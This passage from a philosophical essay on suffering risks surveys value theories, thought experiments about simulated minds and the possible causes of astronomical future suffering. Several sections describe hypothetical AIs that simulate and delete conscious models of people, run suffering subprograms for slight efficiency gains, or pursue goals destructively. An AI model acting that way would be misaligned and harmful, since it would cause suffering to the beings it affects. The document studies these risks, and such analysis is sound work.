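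The first row would be the same even if the share of bads were much smaller than 1%. A billionth of 10²² stars is still 10¹³ star systems, more than enough to reach the floor. So on these views, a future can be almost entirely happy and still be worth nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about bounded views if something prevents such threats.

A view could avoid this problem by setting the floor on badness closer to zero than the ceiling on goodness. If the ceiling is 10 and the floor is −1, any future with enough good and bad to approach both limits is worth about 9, even if it contains a billion star systems of torment for every happy one. Forethought calls such a view entirely implausible.

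### The cost of a floor, and of having none

Forethought considers any meaningful floor implausible, and the formula shows why. A future with a million star systems full of torment and nothing good is worth −0.999999. Under separate aggregation, adding one common-sense utopia raises that value by 0.5, while adding another 10²⁰ star systems of torment lowers it by less than 0.000001. Someone who accepts such a floor should therefore welcome the utopia even if it came with all that extra torment.

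Joint aggregation avoids this problem with a small utopia, but it gives the wrong answer about some gambles. Suppose the inhabitants of the same future are offered a coin toss. On heads, enough goods appear to balance the existing torment, which brings the total to zero. On tails, 10²⁰ more star systems fill with torment, which takes the total from −0.999999 to almost exactly −1. The average is about −0.5, so joint aggregation counts the gamble as a great improvement.

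Whether or not badness has a floor, joint aggregation has another difficulty, which Forethought calls "scale tipping". If N goods balance one bad, a future with a million galaxies of bads and N million galaxies of goods has a total value of zero, the same as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make that future mostly-great. It seems odd that one star could make such a difference to a future with a million galaxies of suffering.

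Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the least implausible bounded views may be those that add up goods and bads separately and have no meaningful floor. They also think a dystopia can always become twice as bad if it grows much larger or its suffering gets worse. This intuition is strong when the additional victims are easy to picture. It is less clear how much it shows about numbers like 10²⁰, which nobody can picture. But a floor low enough to matter would also be reached at much smaller numbers.

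Views without a floor have their own problem, because a small chance of an enormously bad future can outweigh everything else. Forethought acknowledges that, for this reason, views that combine a ceiling and joint aggregation with a very deep floor or none may favour extinction. They might not if aliens would settle the same region after human extinction and were even more likely to fill it with suffering.

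Caution about risk can have a similar effect without changing the theory of value. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew still measures an outcome's value by simply summing human happiness and suffering, but he replaces expected value with a rule that gives extra weight to worse outcomes. Such a rule lets a person prefer a safe, modest gain to a coin toss between 100 units and nothing. Pettigrew finds that it can favour hastening extinction where expected value would favour delaying it, because survival makes long miserable futures possible as well as long happy ones.

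### Reasons to think that the worst outweighs the best

Whether or not badness has a floor, the worst feasible future might be further below zero in value than the best is above it. Some reasons for thinking so come from suffering-focused ethics, the family of moral views that give special priority to reducing suffering. Milder versions hold that it takes more happiness to outweigh a given amount of suffering than other views suppose. On stricter versions, some suffering is so terrible that no amount of happiness can outweigh it. Someone with such a view would rather prevent one lifetime of unrelieved torture than create a trillion trillion blissful lives.

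The strictest version is negative utilitarianism, on which one outcome is worse than another if it contains more suffering. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, traces it to Karl Popper's remark that "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure", though Popper later rejected that reading. On this view, a future in which nobody suffers has a value of zero, the highest possible, and there is no limit to how bad a future can be.

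One argument for an asymmetry appeals to the trade-offs people would accept. According to Brian Tomasik's website Reducing Suffering, for most people no single emotional experience is good enough to be worth enduring torture for the same length of time. Someone who would refuse to endure a minute of the worst experience in exchange for a minute of the best is judging the worst to be more bad than the best is good.

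The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* questions whether the best pleasure could match the worst pain even in principle. If people are mainly motivated to relieve needs and desires that bother them, there may be no pleasure greater than perfect contentment. Some Epicureans similarly held that pleasure reaches its limit when all pain is gone. On this view, happiness is limited by its nature, while suffering need not be. The view is hard to reconcile with pleasures people enjoy without having wanted them beforehand, such as an unexpected piece of music, unless every such pleasure relieves an unnoticed need.

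Althaus and Gloor remarked that many people would not care strongly about a brain that appeared by chance in empty space and felt intensely happy for a few seconds, because its happiness would not be part of an actual life. But a few seconds of agony seem bad even outside a life. If that is right, good outcomes have to meet more conditions than bad ones, and there are more bad ways than good ways to arrange a given amount of matter.

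MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) compares "eutopia", its term for the best possible future, with "anti-eutopia", the worst. MacAskill accepted that anti-eutopia is more bad than eutopia is good, but argued that anti-eutopia is so much less likely that the comparison still favours optimism. People often produce good things because they want them for themselves or others, whereas bad things are mostly side effects of pursuing something else, and very few agents systematically pursue what is bad because it is bad.

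The combined expected value of eutopia and anti-eutopia depends on how likely each is and on how good or bad each would be. If anti-eutopia is 100 times as bad as eutopia is good, the expected value is positive only if eutopia is more than 100 times as likely. On the view that no amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering, no ratio of probabilities is high enough.

*Trish's Shortform*, a forum post, summarises MacAskill's position as saying that the very best futures are somewhat plausible and the very worst are not. Trish is highly uncertain about this and finds the reasoning unpersuasive. The comparison also leaves out most possible futures, which are neither the best nor the worst. People who want cheap meat can sustain factory farming without being sadists, and a civilisation that caused suffering as a side effect could still be very bad. MacAskill's argument that few agents seek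 out badness gives little reassurance about such futures.

### Replies from symmetry and evolution

Defenders of symmetrical hedonism reply that equally intense pleasure and pain are equally important, and that people's sense of an asymmetry reflects how human brains evolved. Reducing Suffering reports an explanation from the researcher Carl Shulman. An animal can lose all its future offspring at once, for example by being eaten, but no single good event, such as one mating, can add nearly as much to its reproductive success. Natural selection would therefore have tended to make the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures.

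A designed mind would not have to inherit that imbalance. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, imagines computers that can run the experiences of animal nervous systems on much less energy. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Hedonium* credits Shulman with the terms hedonium, the arrangement of resources that produces the most pleasure, and dolorium, the arrangement that produces the most pain. Shulman argues that the two are equally efficient, so a joule could produce as much pleasure as pain. Pleasures could also be far more intense than any that humans have felt.

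If Shulman is right that equally intense pain and pleasure take the same energy, and the moral exchange rate between them is 1, a universe of dolorium is exactly as bad as a universe of hedonium is good. Differences in energy use and moral weight multiply, so if pain takes a tenth of the energy of equally intense pleasure and has ten times the moral weight, the worst future is 100 times as bad as the best is good.

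Simon Knutsson (2017) agrees that beings could be created with greater capacities for both pleasure and pain than humans have, but disputes Shulman's claim that the two are equally efficient. Part of the difficulty is choosing a unit. If a unit of pleasure or pain is whatever a joule can produce, pleasure and pain are equally efficient by definition, but this doesn't show how much they matter. If a unit of pleasure is instead the amount that morally balances a unit of pain, measuring efficiency requires first deciding how much pleasure that is. The question of whether they are equally efficient has a factual answer only if intensity can be measured without relying on energy or moral judgment, and nobody has such a measure for minds that do not yet exist.

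Reports of extreme pleasure offer some support for the symmetrical view. Forethought cites Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of life for a few hours of the joy of love, and Fyodor Dostoevsky, who thought a few seconds of bliss during an epileptic seizure might be worth ten years of life. Trading ten years for five seconds implies a ratio of about 60 million to one. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that both writers were exaggerating. Even so, the reports suggest that ordinary pleasures are a poor guide to how good an experience could be.

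The evolutionary explanation accounts for why the worst human pains feel stronger than the best human pleasures, but it does not show that people are wrong about how bad those pains are. A suffering-focused philosopher can accept this explanation and still hold that no happiness, however intense, makes up for torture. The explanation is most useful against arguments that infer the limits of designed minds directly from human experience, because evolution set the range of what humans can feel but would not set that range for designed minds.

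Critics of negative utilitarianism object instead to its implications. In 1958, the philosopher R. N. Smart imagined a weapon that could kill every human being instantly and painlessly. Everybody would have suffered at least a little if they had lived, so negative utilitarianism seems to imply that using the weapon would be better than letting people live. Mogensen points out that killing only humans would leave other animals to suffer, perhaps more than before, so the view implies instead that ending all sentient life would be better. This is hardly more attractive, since it means that a universe of flourishing people in which one person stubs a toe is worse than an empty one. Mogensen notes that few contemporary philosophers take negative utilitarianism seriously, but finds something compelling in Popper's underlying idea that suffering requires a response in a way that the mere absence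 of pleasure does not.

### How different views rank the outcomes

The procreation asymmetry is a milder view that keeps part of that idea. It holds that adding a life not worth living makes the world worse, but adding a life worth living makes it neither better nor worse. Some philosophers have concluded that extinction would then be best, since some future people will be miserable and the happiness of the rest adds no value. Mogensen argues that this conclusion doesn't follow.

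Suppose one person has a lifetime welfare of 5. By the asymmetry, adding two people at 1 makes the outcome neither better nor worse. A third outcome, in which those two people are at −1 and 5 instead, is plausibly better than the second, because one loses two units and the other gains four. If the third outcome is better than the second, and the second is no worse than the first, then the third cannot be worse than the first. So adding a miserable life together with a good one need not make things worse. The economist and philosopher John Broome calls the neutrality of good lives "greedy", because it can cancel out bad things as well as good ones.

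Mogensen uses the same reasoning against David Benatar, who holds that coming into existence is always a harm because every life contains some suffering. Benatar allows that a life with mild pleasure and no pain would be no worse than never existing. Such a life might have welfare of 1 in each of two periods. A life with 5 in the first period and −1 in the second seems better. If it is, it can't be worse than never existing, even though it contains suffering.

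Critical-level utilitarianism counts each life as its welfare minus a critical level, which may be above zero. If that level is 5, a life with welfare of 1 counts as −4. A permanent stagnation in which ten billion people have lives barely worth living would then be worse than extinction, even though all of them would be glad to be alive. Digital minds could make the number of such lives much larger. Mogensen cites the economist Robin Hanson's forecast of an economy of copied brains that makes heavy use of "spurs", copies that exist for a few minutes or hours to do one task. Under critical-level utilitarianism, trillions of short, mildly pleasant lives could make a future very bad without any of the copies suffering.

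On some views, large amounts of mild suffering cannot outweigh the good in a future. What Mogensen calls lexical total utilitarianism divides welfare into a higher and a lower component, and the lower matters only when the totals of the higher are equal. A few lives rich in the higher goods can then outweigh any number of lives that are only barely not worth living. Mogensen suggests that, on one disputed estimate of their welfare, the nearly 9 billion chickens raised for meat in the United States in 2007 might have had such lives. A trillion minds in mild discomfort might too. But if agony belongs to the higher component, the suffering of a civilisation of tormented minds could still outweigh the higher goods.

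Averaging also puts a floor on badness. If a population's value is the average welfare of everyone who ever lives, it can never fall below the welfare of the worst possible life, however many people live that way. A trillion tortured lives are then hardly worse than a billion. But this view also implies that adding tortured lives improves the world if they are slightly less terrible than the existing average.

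The table compares extinction, the million-year tyranny and the civilisation of suffering minds, which has 10,000 times as much misery as the tyranny, at the same intensity. It assumes that extinction ends all sentient life and that the other two futures contain no happiness.

| View | Is extinction better than the tyranny? | How much worse is the civilisation of suffering minds than the tyranny? |
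|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Yes | 10,000 times |
| Bounded view with the tyranny halfway to the floor | Yes | Twice |
| Negative utilitarianism | Yes | 10,000 times |
| View on which nothing outweighs extreme suffering | Yes | Worse, and beyond any multiple if only the minds suffer extremely |
| Procreation asymmetry | Yes | Worse, by an amount that depends on how bad lives add up |
| Critical-level utilitarianism | Yes | 10,000 times, if the lives are equally long |
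| Average utilitarianism | Yes, if lives so far have been better on average | Hardly at all |

The views differ much more sharply on mixed futures. On total utilitarianism, the future with 10²⁵ unhappy beings among 10³⁵ happy ones is almost as good as it would be without the unhappy ones. On a view with equal limits and separate aggregation, it is worth about zero if those numbers are large enough to reach both limits. It is far worse than extinction on the same view without a floor, and also on negative utilitarianism. On the procreation asymmetry, it need not be worse than extinction, because the happy lives can neutralise the unhappy ones.

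## Thought experiments about simulated minds

In the earlier examples, the misery of trillions of minds is assumed. Showing that a future this bad is possible requires describing it well enough for others to check whether it makes sense. Writers on the subject often do this with stories, many from science fiction. The useful stories change one or two features of ordinary suffering, such as its speed or the possibility of escape, and keep the rest familiar.

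### Months of confinement in a few seconds

Daniel began the 2017 talk with a story from "White Christmas", a 2014 episode of the British television series *Black Mirror*. A technician called Matt trains digital copies of people to run their owners' homes. The copy of a customer named Greta lives in an egg-shaped device and refuses to be a virtual butler. Matt speeds up the copy's time so that it endures months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds, and it then obeys him.

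In the episode, the confinement lasts six months for the copy. If Matt waits five seconds, the copy is running at about three million times real time, or a tenth of a year per second. At that rate, a copy left running for ten hours would experience 3,600 years. At the end of the episode, a police officer sets another character's copy to run even faster, at 1,000 years a minute, with the same Christmas song on repeat. A single day at this setting would last 1.4 million years for the copy, longer than the tyranny in the opening example.

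Copying uploads multiplies the total again. Daniel asked the audience to imagine a very large population of uploads confined as Greta was. If 2.5 billion copies ran at Greta's speed for one year, they would experience about 8 × 10¹⁵ years of confinement, as much misery as the million-year tyranny. Ten thousand times as many copies would match the misery of the civilisation of suffering minds.

For a given amount of computing power, though, speed doesn't increase total suffering. Running a mind three million times faster takes roughly three million times as much computation per second, and the same computer could instead run three million copies at ordinary speed. But speed removes the chance of rescue, because an inspector who discovers the device within a day may arrive more than 8,000 subjective years too late. In a human dystopia, a revolt or the tyrant's death can still come in time for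 some victims.

Daniel said the story was virtually certain not to happen in that form. It also isn't an s-risk, since very few minds suffer in it. It is mainly useful for showing that someone like Matt, who only wants obedience, might make software suffer terribly without wishing to cause suffering.

### Minds created for research and prediction

*Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011) describes possible victims that, unlike Greta's copy, have no name, voice or person's memories. A superintelligence might simulate evolution on many kinds of planets to learn what kinds of alien life exist. The simulations would include wild animals, most of which die in pain soon after birth. Scientists might also explore minds that never evolved anywhere. Tomasik imagines them running decillions of reinforcement learners (programs that adjust their behaviour in response to rewards and penalties)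 that are self-aware enough to feel pain as well as pleasure.

A decillion is 10³³. If that many learners each felt one second of pain before being switched off, the total would be about 3 × 10²⁵ years, which is 400,000 times the misery in the civilisation of suffering minds. But none of them would live long enough to have what anyone would call a terrible life. The case therefore separates the number of victims from almost everything else that makes a dystopia bad. It also tests whether very brief pains can be added together as this calculation does. Because the learners also feel pleasure, the project's total value could even be positive.

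Other simulations on Tomasik's list have more practical purposes. An AI preparing for war might simulate huge numbers of possible battles in fine detail. Some of the learning programs inside a large AI might resemble the brain's pain processes closely enough to suffer, and their owner might keep using them because they were profitable.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom introduced the term "mind crime" for serious wrongs done to conscious minds inside a computation. The usual example is an AI that simulates humans to learn about human psychology and then destroys the simulations. *Superintelligence 12*, Katja Grace's post for a reading group on the book, lists two other motives. The AI might use simulated minds for blackmail, or to make people outside the simulation unsure whether they are simulated themselves.

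An AI could commit mind crime while pursuing an ordinary goal. To predict how a person would respond to an offer, for example, it needs a model of that person. The more accurate the prediction has to be, the more of the person's thinking the model may have to reproduce, and at some point the model might become conscious. Once the AI has its answer, it can delete the model to free memory.

The AI could run many models of each living person. If it ran a thousand models of each of 8 billion people for an hour apiece, the models would together experience about 900 million years. After about nine years of doing this daily, the total would pass the 3 trillion years that all humans have lived so far. Those hours wouldn't need to be painful for the AI's purpose, but an AI studying how people respond to grief or threats would have reason to model both.

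This argument has a weak step, because an AI that can model people so accurately might not need to simulate whole people. It could work with probabilities, as a forecaster can estimate the chance of rain without tracking every drop. But even a simplified model of a person might be detailed enough to be conscious.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed a safeguard called a nonperson predicate, a test that labels each program either "definitely not a person" or "don't know". Labelling every program "don't know" would be safe but useless. To be useful, the test has to clear some programs that are complex enough to predict human behaviour, and that looks very hard. Asking a powerful AI to devise the test could itself be dangerous, since the AI might create many borderline minds in the process.

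In an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher ranked mind crime below two other kinds of AI failure that Bostrom discussed. In one, an AI achieves its goal in a destructive way that its programmers didn't foresee. In the other, it turns everything within reach into equipment for pursuing its goal. Both harm people in the outside world, whereas mind crime harms virtual beings inside the machine's computation. Danaher still accepted that mind crime could be just as bad as a moral catastrophe in the real world. His ranking fits a discussion of threats to humanity but not a comparison of whole futures, because where a mind runs doesn't affect how much it suffers.

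One commenter on *Superintelligence 12* thought an AI would still be a qualified success if it mistreated simulated minds only until it matured, because the benefits would outweigh the harm by a huge factor. That judgment depends on how much happiness it takes to outweigh a given amount of suffering, and it fails if nothing can outweigh extreme suffering.

### Torment without the escape of death

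In Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), a military supercomputer called AM becomes sentient, kills nearly all of humanity out of hatred, and keeps five survivors alive underground to torture them. It extends their lives indefinitely and prevents them from killing themselves. After 109 years, two of the survivors realise that they can kill the others. Four of the five die, and AM cannot revive them. It turns the last, Ted, into a soft, slow-moving creature that cannot harm itself, and alters his sense of time to worsen his suffering.

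Five people tortured for 109 years experience 545 years of torment, which is negligible beside any of the totals above. The story is therefore a good test of whether inescapability matters apart from quantity. Readers who find Ted's fate worse than that of a prisoner who suffers equally but will die at 80 may be responding only to the extra years. A better comparison is between two prisoners who suffer equally for the same number of years, only one of whom could choose to die at any time. If the other prisoner's fate still seems worse, the lack of escape makes suffering worse in itself, and counting years of misery is not enough to measure how bad a fate is.

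AM also has less control over its victims than an operator could have over software. The four who die escape for good because AM has no saved copies of them. AM tortures people because it hates them, a motive Matt does not need. As MacAskill argued about the worst possible future, very few agents pursue what is bad for its own sake, so the story gives little reason to expect a fate like this, though it illustrates how severe one could be.

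### Societies with nobody to suffer

Other thought experiments involve no suffering. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines "a Disneyland with no children", a society with structures far more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, but with no being that is conscious or whose welfare matters morally.

A society made up only of machines with no conscious experience scores zero, the same as extinction. Wealth and technology usually make a future better by improving lives, but here nobody benefits from them, so even a trillion working factories add no value. This assumes that no sentient animals remain either.

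Suppose a harsh tyranny rules 8 billion people whose lives are still worth living. Their total welfare is positive, so the tyranny, despite its poverty and fear, ranks above Bostrom's society of machines. If conditions worsen until those lives are worse than nothing, the total becomes negative and the society of machines ranks higher. Both versions of the tyranny are dystopias, so calling a society a dystopia doesn't determine whether it ranks above or below an empty future.

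Negative utilitarianism would instead rank the society of machines above both tyrannies, and so would critical-level utilitarianism if the critical level is high enough. The society's score of zero also depends on a theory of what matters. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom note that some accounts of moral status do not require consciousness. On such an account, the machines might have goals that matter morally, and the society would then score above or below zero depending on whether the machines achieved them.

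A universe of "happiness machines" is harder to score because "happiness" could mean that the machines feel happy or only that their reward signals are at their maximum. In the second sense, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would be happy in a universe full of paperclips, but few people would consider that universe a great success. If the machines feel nothing, their universe scores zero for the same reason as Bostrom's society.

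The machines might instead feel intense bliss but have no friends, projects or knowledge of the world. A classical utilitarian would consider them hedonium, and might judge a universe filled with it the best possible future. Qualia Computing's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019) treats this as a serious option. It describes a compromise in which people start a "utilitronium shockwave", an expanding wave that turns nearly everything within the cosmological horizon into utilitronium, the form of matter that produces the most welfare. The wave spares only the people's own tiny region of ordinary or enhanced minds.

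Yudkowsky would regard a universe containing only such machines as a great loss. In the essay *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, he lists art, science, love and freedom among the things he values for their own sake. He wants a life with real complications, not just the feeling of them. He would also care if a powerful agent secretly manipulated people's futures, even if they never found out.

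The utilitarian would lose almost nothing by the compromise, because an island that used one star out of 10²² would reduce the universe's possible bliss by only that fraction. Whether it would satisfy someone with Yudkowsky's values depends on whether the value of friendship, art and freedom keeps growing with the number of people who enjoy them. One star may be nearly enough if that value soon levels off, but if it grows in proportion, the island has almost none of the value that the universe could have held. So people who agree that nobody suffers in this universe can still rate it anywhere from close to zero to close to the best possible.

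### Whether software can feel

If software cannot feel, neither Greta's copy nor Tomasik's simulated animals suffer. Bostrom's *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* assumes that a computer running a suitable program would be conscious, though it acknowledges that this is "not entirely uncontroversial". The assumption requires only that some program would be conscious, not that every program that behaves like a human would be.

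Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024), in *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, call the view that minds can be made of different materials "substrate neutrality". Biological essentialism is the opposing view that only living things can be conscious, perhaps because consciousness depends on certain proteins or on metabolism.

David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, writes in HedWeb's *Objections* that he sees no evidence that simulated people would feel anything, any more than simulated hurricanes feel wet. He adds that computers beat the human world champion at chess without any hint of consciousness, while some very stupid animals suffer horribly. A supporter of substrate neutrality can reply that although a simulated hurricane is not wet, a simulated calculator gives real answers. The hurricane comparison supports Pearce only if feeling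 is more like wetness than like calculation, which is what the two sides disagree about.

Pearce also conjectures that ordinary computers lack unified experience. A person who sees a face and hears a voice has a single experience of both, although different parts of the brain process them. Explaining this unity is known as the binding problem. If quantum coherence in living brains explains it, an ordinary computer would contain at most countless separate specks of experience and would feel nothing as a whole. The conjecture requires experience to be a basic feature of the physical world, which Pearce expects most scientists to find unacceptable. Pearce admits that none of this reasoning is decisive.

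One of these doubts applies to Greta's confinement. Pearce claims that a computation that takes milliseconds will not feel the same as one that takes millennia. If he is right, a copy running at three million times normal speed might be conscious without experiencing anything like six months alone.

Even if software could feel, Pearce doubts that advanced beings would recreate the lives of their ancestors. "Running an ancestor-simulation" sounds like a research project, but it would mean recreating Auschwitz, slavery and the burning of witches. Such beings could simulate paradises instead, and Pearce expects greater intelligence to include a better understanding of what others feel. HedWeb concedes that this argument is "long on rhetorical questions and short on definitive proof". It is also more relevant to Tomasik's simulations of evolution than to mind crime, because an AI that models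 people only to predict them need not have any empathy and may not even recognise that its models can suffer.

If Pearce is right that computers can't suffer, the worst futures would need biological victims. Tomasik suggests that humans could create them by spreading wild animals to other planets. But life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy, so far fewer minds could suffer than if computers used all of it.

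Doubt about whether minds are conscious reduces their expected suffering in proportion. Even so, the million-year tyranny has more expected misery than the civilisation of suffering minds only if the chance that those minds can feel is below one in 10,000. *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* (Saad, 2023) gives a probability of about 60% that large simulations with conscious minds will become feasible if technological progress doesn't halt in the next century. This is one philosopher's estimate, but it would have to be thousands of times too high to reverse the comparison.

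Doubts about consciousness weaken one of Daniel's arguments. Daniel held that anyone who worries about extinction caused by AI but not about s-risks has the burden of proof, because s-risks require only technology that people concerned with AI are already considering. But an AI could kill everyone without being conscious, whereas most scenarios of vast suffering require conscious software. This extra condition makes s-risks less likely unless something else compensates for it.

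An observer might also be unable to tell Bostrom's empty society from one full of suffering machines. Fernandez and colleagues consider four cases, according to whether AI systems are conscious and whether society believes they are. They judge the worst case to be the one where AI is conscious but society believes it is not, because people could then cause enormous suffering without recognising it. The second worst is where society wrongly believes AI is conscious, because people might sacrifice their own interests, or even give up their place in the world, for machines that feel nothing.

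### Why a detailed story can mislead

Stories can make a future seem more likely than it is. In one of Saad's scenarios, emulated brains arrive in 2090 and take over most human work. They live mainly in simulations because that is cheaper than giving them robot bodies. Some countries ban virtual labour, but the work moves to countries that allow it, and opposition gradually fades. This story can't be more probable than the bare claim that emulated brains will one day do most work, since it is only one way the claim could come true, but many readers will find the story more believable.

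Each condition added to a scenario lowers its probability. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar argument in a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 12*. In his example, an evil genius who wanted to build an army of murderous robots would have to combine a desire for pointless mass murder with technical brilliance, have a secretive, loyal and competent team, and avoid detection, betrayal and bad luck. The argument counts against any future that requires deliberate cruelty on a large scale. It has less force where suffering is a by-product of something that many people want.

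It also has less force against a general risk that could come about in many ways. If 200 incompatible scenarios each have a probability of one in a thousand, there is a 20% chance that one of them happens. Saad thinks that no specific scenario involving large simulations stands out as especially likely, and he uses stories only to help newcomers take an abstract risk seriously. He warns that readers may treat a flaw in one story's details as a reason to lower their estimate of the general risk. This is a fair point, but by the same reasoning, adding another story doesn't show that the general risk is large.

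Daniel argued that people tend to underestimate the probability of events that have never happened, because they often judge how probable something is by how easily they can recall an example. This may explain why someone who first hears about cosmic suffering finds the idea absurd. But "White Christmas" gives viewers an example they can easily recall, so the same habit could make them overestimate the risk.

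Tomasik suspects that something totally unexpected, such as a discovery in physics or neuroscience, will cause most future suffering. If so, existing stories are a poor guide to what would happen. But an unexpected discovery might equally make new kinds of happiness possible, and the fact that nobody can imagine it does not show which effect would be greater.

### The resemblance to Pascal's wager

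In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal considered the argument that people should obey religious commands, however unlikely they think God's existence is, because hell would be too terrible to risk. Arguments about vast numbers of suffering minds can look similar because they also combine an uncertain premise with an enormous harm.

Daniel argued that worries about s-risks differ from Pascal's wager. The wager relies on one arbitrarily chosen collection of ancient books, which gives no good reason to think one kind of hell more probable than its rivals. Worries about s-risks are based on scientific theories and general knowledge about the world, which people can use to estimate how probable different futures are. Daniel thought that such reasoning could, in principle, show that the probability of an s-risk is not negligible.

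One standard objection to Pascal's wager is that a god who punishes unbelievers and a god who punishes believers give opposite reasons for action, and without evidence for either god, the reasons cancel out. In thought experiments about simulated minds, the reasons need not cancel out, because evidence about computers, brains and human behaviour can favour some futures over others.

Daniel's argument about scientific evidence does not answer the objection that the stakes can grow faster than the probability shrinks, because a thought experiment can include any number of copies. At a probability of one in 10¹⁵, the civilisation of suffering minds still adds 80,000 years of expected misery. If it were a million times larger and a thousand times less likely, the figure would rise to 80 million years. Someone who refuses to base choices on such tiny probabilities can accept everything Daniel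 says about scientific evidence and still ignore s-risks unless their probability is reasonably high.

On Saad's estimates, at least the first steps do not seem far-fetched. He thinks there is a 60% chance that large conscious simulations become feasible and, if they do, about a 75% chance that someone will run them on a large scale. Together these give a 45% chance of large-scale simulations, including happy ones. For the result to be far worse than a dystopia, the simulations would also have to contain vast numbers of minds, cause more misery than happiness, and continue for a long time. If each of those three conditions has a one-in-ten chance given the ones before it, the overall probability is about one in 2,200, which is high enough to take seriously without Pascal's reasoning. The comparison with Pascal is fair if each has a one-in-a-million chance, since the overall probability is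 then below one in 10¹⁸.

Deciding how to respond can raise the problem of opposing reasons again. Publicising ways to torture digital minds might lead to laws against such torture, or it might give a blackmailer ideas. Without evidence about which effect is stronger, the reasons for and against publicity cancel out, as they do with Pascal's rival gods.

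## How futures of mass suffering could come about

Saad's 45% chance of large conscious simulations does not explain why anyone would run simulations full of misery. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts the possible causes into three classes. An s-risk is incidental if the suffering is a side effect of pursuing some other goal, agential if someone wants to cause harm or threatens to, and natural if it arises without any powerful agent. Baumann offered the examples in each class as informed guesses, and thought that together they might account for only a small fraction of s-risks, because most may have causes nobody has imagined yet.

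The classes are based on causes, so the same kind of suffering can fall into different classes. Animals that starve on a distant planet are a natural s-risk if they evolved there and an incidental one if humans brought them. Some cases are hard to classify. Baumann counts violent games with sentient characters as incidental, because the players want the spectacle. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) discusses similar games alongside sadism. The distinction still matters in practice, because a cheap, painless substitute would satisfy someone who is indifferent to the suffering but would not satisfy a sadist.

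### Suffering as a by-product

Incidental suffering occurs when the most efficient way to reach a goal causes suffering and the decision-maker is unwilling to give up enough efficiency to avoid it. Suppose a workforce of digital minds that feel pain produces 1% more than a painless one. An owner willing to give up 2% of output to avoid causing pain would choose the painless workforce, but would choose the other if the difference were 5%. An AI that doesn't care about suffering would choose the workforce that feels pain however small its advantage. In their article for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor argued that such an AI would create suffering minds for "even the slightest benefit" to its objectives. It might do so while building worker robots, factories, machinery for colonising space, or supercomputers that simulate the early Earth.

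According to Sotala and Gloor, pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, and the fact that it evolved suggests that it may be the simplest way to do so. A superintelligence that needed large numbers of subordinate programs might therefore give them something similar. Tomasik calls such programs "suffering subroutines". Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a billion of them suffered, there would be 10¹⁶ victims, about 85,000 times the number of people ever born.

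An AI with good intentions could make the same choice. Sotala and Gloor imagine a superintelligence that follows classical utilitarianism and accepts Bostrom's estimate that 10¹⁴ potential lives are lost for each second that space colonisation is delayed. If redesigning the colonising robots so that they don't suffer took a day, about 9 × 10¹⁸ potential lives would be lost. The AI would launch the robots at once unless their suffering was as bad as the loss of that many happy lives. A different AI might care only about humans, or about minds like theirs, and ignore everything else it creates.

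One objection is that an indifferent system may build nothing conscious. Soares expected few superintelligences to be conscious, and the same might be true of their subordinate programs. An engineer can make a robot avoid damage without making the damage hurt, whereas evolution had to work with nervous systems. Sotala and Gloor accept that much depends on what suffering requires. If very simple algorithms can suffer, an AI that never considers suffering will probably run huge numbers of them. If suffering requires something specific, such as a particular kind of self-model, the AI will create suffering less often. Even conscious programs might not need pain. Sotala and Gloor mention Pearce's suggestion that differences between greater and lesser pleasure, or "gradients of bliss", could motivate a mind.

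A second objection is that accidental pleasure may match accidental pain. Althaus and Gloor admit that many of the same processes could produce happy subroutines. They reply that anyone who gives suffering even somewhat more weight than happiness should still expect the bad to outweigh the good in futures shaped by indifferent processes. They also think matter can be arranged in more bad ways than good ones, which would make accidental suffering more likely than accidental pleasure.

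The first part of this reply is sound if pain and pleasure are about equally common, but it should not persuade someone with an exchange rate of 1. The second part assumes the AI picks arrangements at random. An optimiser picks whatever works best, so the result depends on whether pain or pleasure is more useful to it.

Sotala and Gloor offer a reason to think a superintelligence would use pain to motivate its workers. The psychologist Barbara Fredrickson proposed that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as flight from danger, while positive ones encourage open-ended activity, such as play, which builds skills and friendships. A superintelligence in full control of its workers would want specific responses from them but might have no use for their friendships. However, Fredrickson's theory concerns human emotions, and an engineer could also use pleasure to reward a narrow task.

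Shulman's work on the energy efficiency of pleasure suggests that deliberately created happiness could outweigh all of this accidental suffering. Suppose that matter arranged to produce pleasure yields a thousand times as much feeling per joule as ordinary digital workers do. Then a civilisation could balance the suffering of all its workers by using 0.1% of its energy for pleasure. A slight preference for happiness among the powerful might be enough, unless a single ruler without compassion prevented it. But Sotala and Gloor note that the same technology could produce suffering just as efficiently, and someone might use it for extortion.

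### Minds that cannot complain

Incidental suffering lasts longer if nobody notices it. Forethought argues that past moral progress depended heavily on mistreated groups being able to speak for themselves, persuade others, protest and strike. Chickens cannot do these things, and people could design digital minds that never complain.

In Forethought's example, the minds willingly accept servitude and even enjoy it, which may be wrong but isn't suffering. It would be worse if they suffered and could not report it. A subroutine inside a larger program may produce no output that a person ever reads. A program that talks to customers can express distress, but its owner has a commercial reason to train it not to. If that training changes only what the program says, the distress continues after the complaints stop. The first digital minds would be especially vulnerable because people would not yet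 know which signs of suffering to look for. People could also make the opposite mistake, because a program trained on human writing could complain without feeling anything.

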